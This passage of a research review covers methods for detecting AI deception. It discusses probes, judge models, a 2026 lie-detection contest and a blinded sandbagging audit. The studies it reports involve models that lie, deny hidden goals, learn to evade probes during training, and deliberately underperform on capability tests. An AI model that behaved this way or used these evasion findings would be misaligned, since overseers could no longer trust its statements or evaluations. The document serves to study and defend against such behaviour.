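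Second, the model's reasoning may mislead both the researchers and the judge. If training taught a model to write "I know the user is female" without believing it, the denial that follows is not a lie. The researchers would still label it a lie, the judge would agree, and their shared mistake would count as a success. Two channels with overlapping errors can appear more accurate than they are in the same way.

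This second problem would make the probes look worse than they are, because a probe that correctly found no lie would be marked wrong. The tests on new tasks make this problem less likely for the gender and mathematics models, but the researchers didn't report such tests for the other four behaviors. So wrong labels could partly explain the probes' low scores.

A fairer test would label the models using evidence the judge doesn't read, such as the French endings they choose in separate conversations. This would remove the overlap, but it would show only that a model generally holds the belief, not that it held the belief while denying it. Cooney and colleagues also raise the unanswered question of whether lies that one method can expose are easier for other methods to detect. If they are, even labels based on separate evidence would favor the detectors.

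### The weak hope and the strong hope

Whether these detectors are good enough depends on what people want from them. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The weak hope, which they think remains plausible, is that a lie detector can be one of many tools for finding out whether a model has been trained to do something harmful. Such a detector can be useful even if it responds to general misbehavior rather than lying itself, because investigators can follow up its warnings in other ways.

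The strong hope is that a detector would support confident claims about a model's beliefs even when the model is dishonest. An example is the claim that there is a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Such claims would be valuable because a single dangerous action might be a mistake that the model won't repeat, while evidence that it knowingly holds a dangerous goal suggests that it will try again. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims.

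A calculation shows how far. Suppose a tester starts with a 20% probability that a model believes it has a hidden goal. A detector catches 35% of lies about such goals and wrongly flags 5% of honest denials, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.65, like the follow-up probe on trained liars. If the model denies having a goal and the detector raises no flag, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.65}{0.2 \times 0.65 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.15$$

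To bring it down to 5% with the same rate of false alarms, the detector would have to catch 80% of the lies. Five clean results from the weaker detector would also be enough if their errors were independent. But if fine-tuning has hidden the lie from the probe, five similar questions will probably produce the same error each time.

Cooney and colleagues sketch a structured argument for claims about what a model believes, stating the evidence and assumptions behind each step. Their example claim is that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. One team builds models that lie, and another tries to detect their lies. The results give an estimate of how often the detector misses a lie, and the argument uses further assumptions to apply that estimate to the real model.

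They identify several gaps in this argument. The team building the liars has to prove what its models believe, which brings back the circularity. A capable model might also recognize the test, make its lies there easy to detect, and save subtler ones for real use. And the test models may be easier to catch than a leading company's model, because the team has less computing power and data. The team could partly make up for this by training its models against the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not do.

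### Training a model against a detector

Developers might also want to train a model against a lie detector to make it more honest, but the model may learn to evade the detector instead. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, examined when each happens. In the experiment, simulated raters tend to prefer a lie to the truth unless a probe flags the lie, so the model gets the best ratings by telling lies that the probe misses.

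Training was more likely to produce honest models if the detector caught most lies, if the model had little chance to try new answers during training, and if a penalty kept it close to an honest original model. Under unfavorable conditions, models lied in more than 85% of their answers. When models learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating their own, the rate of lying stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic quality. FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), recommends training only against detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

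The reward in that experiment was designed to favor undetected lies. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied a more realistic case, where models learn to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that works only on the specific tests. Some models learned to evade the probe by justifying the cheating in their answers. Training could still produce honest models if the penalty for triggering the probe was large enough and training kept the model close enough to the original.

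A detector's error rates from before training may therefore no longer apply in a combined estimate. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, the models that still lied after training almost always went undetected. A lie is then about as likely as an honest statement to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag is almost no evidence of honesty. A detector that developers kept out of training should be more reliable, but it also needs retesting. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a model's activations can change during training until a probe no longer detects its deception, even when training does not penalize the model for triggering the probe.

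## A 2026 contest in detecting lies

Cooney and colleagues scored their detectors one at a time. Teams in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest, could combine detectors however they liked. The organizers used the same lies to test methods with and without access to a model's internals.

### The rules

Cadenza Labs ran the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large open-weight models. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and the prizes totaled $50,000. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector.

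The suspect models came from three families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some lied because of their prompts, while others had fine-tuning that changed the style of their lies, which ranged from a bare "False" to a claim that Somalia is a kind of pasta. Teams could try their detectors on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, but the final ranking used hidden test data. As in Liars' Bench, the organizers labeled lies by comparing a model's statements with its neutral answers.

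In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect and use a small trusted judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect's activations and output probabilities. A detector that asked the suspect a question and read the probability of "yes" therefore counted as white-box, even if it used no probe. Detectors had no internet access, so they could get facts only from the judge or the suspect.

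### EleutherAI's detector

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, led both tracks for most of the month. Its black-box detector runs the judge four times on each transcript. The judge first answers the user's question from its own knowledge, with the suspect's final reply hidden. It then rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging, without assessing whether the claims are true. Finally, it decides whether the reply was honest (option A) or deceptive (option B), then decides again with the options swapped.

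The swap matters because models often choose one letter more than the other whatever it stands for, as Llama did in Sobotka and colleagues' games. Let *s* be the log-odds of a "deceptive" verdict without this bias, and suppose the bias adds *b* when "deceptive" is option A and subtracts *b* when it is option B. The log-odds in the two orders are then *s* + *b* and *s* − *b*, which average to *s*. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the judge gives "deceptive" a probability of 82% in one order and 38% in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 62%.

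EleutherAI prompts the judge to call a reply deceptive if any confident claim in it is false. This mostly tests accuracy, so a reply can be called deceptive because of a sincere mistake.

The white-box version adds a self-evaluation. It shows the suspect its own conversation as a transcript to audit, asks whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compares the probabilities the suspect gives to "no" and "yes". The self-evaluation and the judge's score count equally in the result.

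The white-box version also has a linear probe. For each model family, EleutherAI built the probe from cases in which a model had been told to lie, subtracting the average activations when it stayed honest from the average when it lied. Both groups had the same instruction, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that instruction. The detector uses the probe only if the suspect used tools and the judge found no factual claim to check.

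These were the AUROCs on the validation sets, including three of the organizers' baselines:

| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| Baseline self-evaluation | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.617 | 0.472 | 0.513 |
| Best baseline probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 |
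| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 |

The baseline judge had already nearly solved Iris, so Notus is the more informative test. EleutherAI's redesign of the judge's task raised the mean AUROC by 0.168, more than eight times the further gain from the white-box additions.

### Where the white-box gain came from

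The white-box additions raised the mean AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945 and the mean balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.890. It is unclear from these gains whether the probe helped, because the self-evaluation was added at the same time. The self-evaluation affected every score, while the probe affected only transcripts with tool use and no checkable claim. If the validation sets contained few such transcripts, the probe made almost no difference.

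About half of the AUROC gain came from Qwen's transcripts in Notus. This fits EleutherAI's observation that Qwen 3.5 27B was very good at judging its own conversations when they were presented as another model's, while Gemma and Nemotron were not. On Nemotron's transcripts in Notus, the additions lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.905 but raised balanced accuracy from 0.762 to 0.850. Since the detector ranked those transcripts worse, part of the improvement in balanced accuracy probably came from a better threshold.

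The self-evaluation also meant that a second model, at least three times the size of the judge, evaluated the replies. In the first week, a team called yy had reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 with a black-box detector, slightly above EleutherAI's final white-box score. The organizers later disqualified the entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. A stronger outside judge might therefore have helped as much as the suspect did. Testing whether the suspect has an advantage in evaluating its own replies would require replacing it with an unrelated model of the same size. Casademunt and colleagues made a similar comparison on censored models and found little difference.

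SAIN, a team from Groningen, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with AUROCs of about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. It used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass over each transcript. Its white-box score was also only about 0.02 higher than its black-box score.

EleutherAI suspects that most strong white-box entries were black-box detectors with a little extra information. At least one probe in the white-box track, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, reads the activations of the trusted judge instead of the suspect's. It can show how the judge processes a transcript, but it adds no direct evidence of what happened inside the suspect.

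### The hidden test

Validation scores were probably too high because teams could submit a new version every 30 minutes and keep whatever worked best. EleutherAI alone produced about 290 detectors, and assembled 28 other datasets to check that its improvements weren't specific to Iris and Notus.

*The Geometry of Lies* reports that the winning white-box entry scored the suspect's own judgment of its transcript. The top entry had a mean AUROC of 0.868 on eight of the hidden test's ten datasets, below the 0.97 that SAIN had reached in validation. The best score was 0.99 on lies by a model hiding that it knew the user was female, but only 0.61 on Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their secret roles.

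The same paper tested a plain linear probe on these eight datasets. The probe computed one weighted sum per reply from each model's middle layer, and was trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its mean AUROC was 0.784, much better than the baseline probes achieved in validation, and would have put it fifth among the 30 published entries. It scored between 0.77 and 0.90 on seven datasets, and 0.505 on Blood on the Clocktower.

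Official probe scores may also have been too low, because the contest's software may not have applied the fine-tuning when a detector read the Qwen models' activations. The probes would then have read the original models instead of the versions fine-tuned to lie. Nobody has yet shown how much a good probe would add to the winning self-evaluation, and *The Geometry of Lies* lists this as an open question.

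### Why a judge can detect a lie in "I don't know"

The judges' success is surprising if they are supposed to detect what another model believes. EleutherAI tested how well a judge could do when the wording of the reply offered no clues. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, then kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They followed each of the 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie only after the questions that Gemma can answer.

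Three judges from different families separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although every reply was identical. The researchers then removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer. Qwen's self-reports predicted Gemma's knowledge about as well as the judges' verdicts had. Whether Qwen could answer correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers compared only questions on which Qwen had the same result, right or wrong, the judges' verdicts were no longer distinguishable from chance.

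The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This works because models learn from much of the same text. In the trivia set, when one model didn't know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with an overall failure rate of about 23%.

A judge's verdict in this experiment is information about the question rather than about the particular model. Any model's claim not to know the capital of France is more suspicious than a claim not to know who won a village chess tournament. In the log-odds rule, this information belongs in the prior. If a tester has already raised the prior because most models can answer the question, adding the judge's verdict would count the same information twice. For the same reason, three judges that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

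The shortcut fails when the suspect and the judge know different things. If developers have removed a dangerous subject from the suspect's knowledge, its honest denial that it knows the subject will look like a lie to a judge that does. A suspect that knows more than the judge can lie about hard questions and appear ignorant. EleutherAI thinks most of the contest's lies were probably about general knowledge, which would have made fact-checking unusually effective.

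Judges may also notice habits of phrasing. EleutherAI observed that models could often deny a true claim immediately but sometimes hedged before asserting a false one. This pattern would be evidence about the suspect's behavior, but the report is anecdotal.

Activations can provide some information about the particular model in these cases. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a direction built from 60 questions that a large model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers followed every question with the same denials and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They tested the direction on 190 replies in which Llama 3.3 70B said exactly "I do not know the answer."

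The AUROC was 0.793. But the lies and honest denials followed different questions, so even a random direction could partly separate them by subject. The top of the range for random directions was 0.733, so the margin was fairly small. The method also worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and failed on a small sample from Gemma.

### Probes that reverse on new data

EleutherAI trained more than ten versions of its linear probe during the contest. These versions often looked promising on the development data, then fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, the researchers ran the five probes they still had on their wider collection. Each was very accurate on some datasets and below chance on others. All five had at least one statistically significant reversal, in which honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

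The knowledge denials in Liars' Bench show how this can happen. In this dataset, a model falsely says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a detector built from role-play in which some characters deny what they know and others are candid. On Llama's replies, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It was responding to the words "I don't know", so on a dataset where the lies are confident claims and the honest replies admit ignorance, it would score the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

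The choice of layer can also reverse a probe's ranking. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, while one trained the same way at layer 40 reached 0.94. Even the layer 40 probe flagged none of the lies at a threshold set on ordinary requests.

A reversed probe is still informative, but a tester can use it only if they know when to flip its sign. EleutherAI dealt with this by keeping one probe and using it only on a narrow set of cases.

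Another solution is to train many probes and choose the one that suits the expected kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 specialized probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. That choice used the test results, so 0.797 is the most that choosing among these probes could achieve on these datasets. Part of the gain would appear even if the probes differed only by chance.

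Specialization helped much more on some datasets than on others. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the fact, the standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, the standard probe scored 0.984 and specialization added only 0.001. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so for those nine the activations contained nearly all the information needed to recognize the lies.

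### FAR.AI's case for white-box methods

Four months before the contest, FAR.AI's researchers argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that white-box methods are more promising than judges. They said that a judge powerful enough to supervise an advanced model may not be trustworthy, and that a trustworthy judge may be too weak. They demonstrated the first problem with a model that judged transcripts accurately, except that it always approved its own transcripts that gave help with biological weapons, which it recognized without any label. Another model used a dubious justification to persuade a weak judge to accept a program that worked only on the test case.

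A judge may also find no sign of a lie in a model's words if the model always denies its goal. FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless given a password. FAR.AI argues that a model which deceives strategically must keep track of the truth it is hiding, so its activations should contain that truth. A linear probe has no goals that another model could appeal to and can't be persuaded. FAR.AI also thinks that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on text, so models are less likely to learn to hide from a probe.

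The contest is evidence against part of this case. Judges did almost as well without access to the suspect's internals, and the probes failed in the way FAR.AI had warned about when it said white-box methods might find it harder to generalize. But the contest didn't test the situations that worry FAR.AI most. The judge was reliable, no model had been trained to deceive it, and general knowledge was probably enough to expose many of the lies. The contestants' probes were also small and trained on narrow data.

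FAR.AI's next study addressed that last weakness. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. The falsehoods contradict either something established earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so anyone can label them without investigating what a particular model believes. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. To score a reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", force the model to answer "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another, and compare the probe's outputs. This cancels the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally.

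On long tasks where an agent secretly pursued a second goal, the best probes did slightly better than the best judges that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the judges. On the second benchmark, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because more general questions caused too many false alarms. A tester who doesn't know what to look for may not choose the right question.

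The more important result involves two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it and is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, and a judge can't use shared knowledge of the world to tell them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Some of that could reflect another difference between the two models, since anything that raises all of one model's scores would also separate them. A second test makes this less likely because it compared transcripts within a single model. Probes distinguished transcripts about the model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with AUROCs of up to 0.997. Training may also have made the real goal more familiar to the model, so the probes could be detecting familiarity rather than a belief that a denial is false. Even so, this is good evidence that activations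 can provide information that a judge can't get from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes were also highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found activation probes became much less accurate.

Lie detectors seem to need broad training data. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But the method was unreliable when the answers differed from those used to train the detector.

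### Misleading without lying

The contest and FAR.AI's probes were both designed to detect statements that a model believes are false, but people can deceive one another without saying anything they believe is false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

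Berger tested whether models could do the same. Each of 97 questions had an honest answer, a lie and a statement that was misleading but not false. For example, when asked what industry Broadcom works in, a model could say that the company originally made LEDs. Given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading statement 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B 67 times and Mistral 7B only 22 times.

Berger then trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers to questions, and applied them to all three kinds of answer.

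| Share flagged as deceptive | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, with the question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, with the question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, with the question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes detected fewer misleading truths than lies when given the statements alone. Including the question helped considerably, perhaps because many of the misleading answers don't really answer it. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats described the prey of African predators. A probe that detects poor answers would flag this without detecting any attempt to mislead. Berger supplied the answers and didn't instruct the model to deceive when recording the activations, so the test can't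 show how the probes would respond to a model that was trying to mislead someone.

The contest's definition also counts as lies some statements that mislead nobody. EleutherAI cites a Liars' Bench reply in which the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, writes that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. But if an agent left a failed test out of a long progress report and wrote nothing false, the rules would not count the omission as a lie. EleutherAI expects such cases to matter more as agents take on longer tasks.

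The coding model could mislead the programmer in this way by saying, "All the existing tests pass," while knowing that none of them includes a leap year. A truth probe should not flag that sentence, and the model could honestly confirm that it was true. The tester would instead have to identify the programmer's likely conclusion, that the function handles leap years correctly, and estimate the model's belief in that claim. The model's decision to write a second leap-year calculation would still be relevant evidence.

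## Conflicting evidence in a blinded test for sandbagging

A model can also mislead people without making any statement, by doing badly on a test it could pass. Researchers call this sandbagging. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so if a model hid its skill at hacking, its developer could release it with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could catch sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how they had been made. The second team could use transcripts, the models' own answers and probes. They had no formula for combining these, so they weighed the evidence by judgment and gave a probability that each model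 was sandbagging.

### Five models and a blinded team

The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that performed like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A model counted as sandbagging if the trigger raised its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. With the trigger, Cedar's accuracy rose from 75% to 90% on reasoning puzzles and from 31% to 58% on capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises where a model searches a computer system for hidden text. Cedar underperformed on several kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag.

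The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, as Oak did. Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with hundreds of extra layers that did nothing, so it had 73 billion parameters but the ability of a model with 8 billion.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. In the second, they had 80 more and could also train the models. They got no feedback on their results between the phases. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. They could compare each model with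 an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B that they knew was benign, but not with the other four models being tested, because a real tester might have only one model to examine.

| Model | Description | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on several kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
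| Maple | Benign, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

These figures are probably more extreme than the investigators' actual beliefs. The Brier rule rewards forecasters for stating their real degree of belief, but in this test any answer between 50% and 90% failed whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated to win. An answer of 49%, just under the limit for a benign model, appears twice in the table and once in an earlier practice game. The direction of each change is therefore more informative than its size.

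### Why the benign models looked guilty

The investigators relied mainly on transcripts and prompting in the first phase, and both produced false alarms. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Yew, which computed exactly what their trusted model did, repeated commands that had already failed. The investigators had expected a large model to be more capable, and treated the shortfall as evidence of sandbagging.

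For the prompting tests, the team tried 16 sets of instructions, including psalms and orders to fail. They reasoned that if an irrelevant text raised a model's score, the model had probably been holding back. But the benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to normal behavior. Maple's success at tic-tac-toe rose from 5% to 48% when the prompt included a winning game, which the team took as strong evidence that it was sandbagging. However, the opponent always played the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves in the example.

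Even the one correct verdict rested partly on a mistake. The investigators were most suspicious of Oak on the reasoning puzzles (92%), where it wasn't sandbagging. Their suspicion was lower on capture-the-flag (75%), even after prompting had raised Oak's score there by 8 points.

Asking the models about themselves didn't help. Cooney and colleagues later asked the same models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging and related behavior. Cedar and Oak both agreed that their training had taught them to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Oak also correctly agreed that it sandbagged only on capture-the-flag tasks with tools. But the original Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such training, also said yes to both questions, so these confessions have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false confessions on the same list, so the same admission from a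 model built on one of them would be much stronger evidence.

### Cedar's transcripts and Cedar's probes

The investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. In one question, Cedar had to count the instruments in a list of furniture and instruments that included five trombones and four chairs. With the trigger, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument, included the chairs after saying it would ignore them, and answered 8. The small model it imitated made similar mistakes and answered 6. Prompting also raised Cedar's scores less than it raised Yew's. These two reassuring results aren't independent, because training a model to imitate a weaker one could produce both.

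The probes, however, suggested that Cedar was sandbagging. The team trained them in much the same way as Apollo Research, using instructions to be honest or dishonest. On many of the tasks, Cedar's deception scores were higher than those for ordinary conversations and for the trusted model, at both a middle layer and the final layer. No other model's scores were so consistently raised. The investigators still put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25% and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

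The team had several reasons for discounting the probes. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. The team could see this effect but couldn't remove it to examine what was left. Oak's final-layer probe also failed a basic check, because its scores didn't rise when the team told Oak to sandbag.

Calibrating the scores was another problem. To tell whether a score is high, a tester needs scores from the same model when it is certainly honest, and the investigators had no task on which they could be sure of that. They used a few simple exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. Maple's final-layer scores were also high compared with these, although Maple was benign. After the game, the researchers found that the difference disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set of ordinary requests.

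Finally, the team had to convince a referee. An investigator can quote a transcript where a mistake looks deliberate, but explaining why a weighted sum of activations shows deception is much harder.

### Was it reasonable to discount the probes?

This caution was partly justified. The investigators were right to ignore Oak's final-layer probe, which later analysis confirmed was useless. But they had trained a separate probe for each model, so the failure on Oak was only weak evidence about Cedar's probe. Cedar also didn't use the double negatives that caused the false alarms on Baobab. Maple's high scores were a better reason for doubt, since they showed that a benign model could look deceptive with no visible cause.

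A rough calculation shows how little weight the probes received. Two of the five models in the practice game had been sandbaggers, so suppose the investigators started at 40%. They had built a convincing case against only one of those two sandbaggers, so suppose a sandbagger has a 50% chance of producing clean transcripts and a benign model always does. The likelihood ratio for clean transcripts is then 0.5, which lowers the probability from 40% to 25%. This is the figure the investigators gave, so on these assumptions they gave the probes no weight at all. If they had thought high scores across many tasks were just three times as likely from a sandbagger, the odds would have been

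$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 0.5 \times 3 = 1$$

or a probability of 50%. Reaching the 90% they needed to win would have taken a ratio of 27, and nothing they knew about their probes justified that. It was therefore reasonable not to accuse Cedar on this evidence, but not to recommend it for deployment.

The assumption about clean transcripts is also too favorable to Cedar. The investigators knew that an opposing team was trying to make sandbaggers look normal and could give benign models strange habits, so a clean transcript is little evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

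The rules also made the probes less persuasive. The team needed legible evidence only to accuse a model, so it could clear Cedar without accounting for its probe scores. The investigators couldn't compare the five models, so they couldn't argue that Cedar's scores stood out.

Later work supports some of their doubts about probes. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes trained to distinguish a sandbagging model from its original version also flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. The investigators' probes learned from a contrast within each model, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. But the investigators had no version of Cedar that they knew to be honest, so they couldn't rule out that some unrelated effect of fine-tuning had raised Cedar's scores.

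### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the investigators trained as many of the models as they had time for, each on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from the test. They repeated the transcript up to 64 times, measured each model's accuracy on the whole test at several points, and kept its best result.

Training a model on one worked physics problem is a behavioral test of whether it already has an ability. One problem can't teach a model graduate-level science, so if its accuracy on the other questions jumps, it could probably have answered many of them before, and the training only removed whatever was stopping it. Cedar's imitation of a weaker model hid its sandbagging from transcript readers but not from this test, because a model that is really weak has no hidden ability for the training to bring out.

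The table gives accuracy before and after this training. The researchers obtained the last two rows, and Yew's results, only after the game.

| Accuracy (%) | Cedar | Oak | Baobab | Maple | Yew | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 75 → 92 | 80 → 87 | 92 → 92 | 91 → 91 | 63 → 69 | 61 → 71 |
| Programming | 44 → 53 | 53 → 59 | 53 → 55 | 57 → 57 | 40 → 40 | 39 → 47 |
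| Graduate-level science | 37 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 55 → 65 | 49 → 54 | 26 → 35 | 30 → 36 |
| Capture-the-flag | 31 → 59 | 28 → 64 | – | – | 18 → 25 | 21 → 25 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 | – | 28 → 98 | 5 → 59 | – | 97 → 100 |

Cedar gained 17 points on both the reasoning puzzles and the science questions. Training it on one science answer also raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Taken at face value, the team's move from 25% to 96% implies a likelihood ratio of 72 for this evidence. That seems high, since the trusted model had also gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles, but together the gains on several unrelated tasks are strong evidence.

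The benign models improved because few models show their full ability by default. A demonstration can teach a model to use the right answer format or to call a tool correctly, which raises its score even if it was never holding back. In tic-tac-toe, the model can memorize the winning moves. Keeping the best of several measurements also makes some random variation look like improvement. Baobab's 10-point gain on the science questions was one reason the investigators kept accusing it of sandbagging.

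The size of a gain can also mislead. Training raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 36 points, but the hidden trigger raised it by only 13. Most of the gain from training therefore came from something other than removing the sandbagging that the first team had trained into Oak.

The investigators never saw that result because they ran out of time to train models on tasks that involve tools. They trained Oak on reasoning puzzles and programming, saw no improvement on other tasks, and lowered their estimate from 93% to 49%. But Oak was sandbagging only on capture-the-flag, and the later analysis showed that training it on other kinds of tasks had almost no effect on its capture-the-flag performance. The investigators were about equally likely to see no improvement whether or not Oak was sandbagging on capture-the-flag, so this should hardly have changed their estimate for that task. Their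 estimate for Yew stayed at 95% because they didn't train it.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove sandbagging even if they can't tell which models are doing it. Training on one demonstration from the test restored full performance in both sandbaggers. The training can also improve benign models, but this does no harm if the aim is to measure ability. It may not work on open-ended tasks, such as research, where nobody can write a reference answer. A model might also perform well whenever it detects that it may be in training, then go back to sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. It also argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

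### Analysis after the game

Once everyone knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers could compare Cedar's deception scores when it was sandbagging with its scores when the prompt contained the trigger, which the investigators couldn't do. The scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging, even among equally correct answers. The weights are the same in both cases, so a general effect of fine-tuning can't explain the difference. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, because Cedar scored as more deceptive in games it played correctly than in games where it blundered.

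New probes trained on examples of instructed sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, picking out Cedar on some tasks and missing Oak. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, say they still don't understand why the probes failed completely on Oak, when its double negatives should only have added noise.

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt sandbagging before the noise damages the underlying ability. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. But the gain correlated with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama (0.74), and this relation was similar with and without the trigger. The method seems to detect that a model is underperforming but not why, a weakness it shares with training on one demonstration.

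The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features in the activations. Features related to programming errors and hedging were prominent in both sandbaggers. But the most active feature in the original Llama during the tests was one for explaining why it can't fulfill an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. An investigator who saw that in an unknown model might well have accused it of sandbagging.

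Signs of sandbagging are much easier to find when you know which models to look at, and Taylor and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would have won the game. Taylor and Bloom think that training on demonstrations might have been enough if the investigators had had more time and the other methods hadn't already misled them. The two games together involved only ten models and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate error rates for any method. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that the same people can't repeat a game of this kind once they know the answers.

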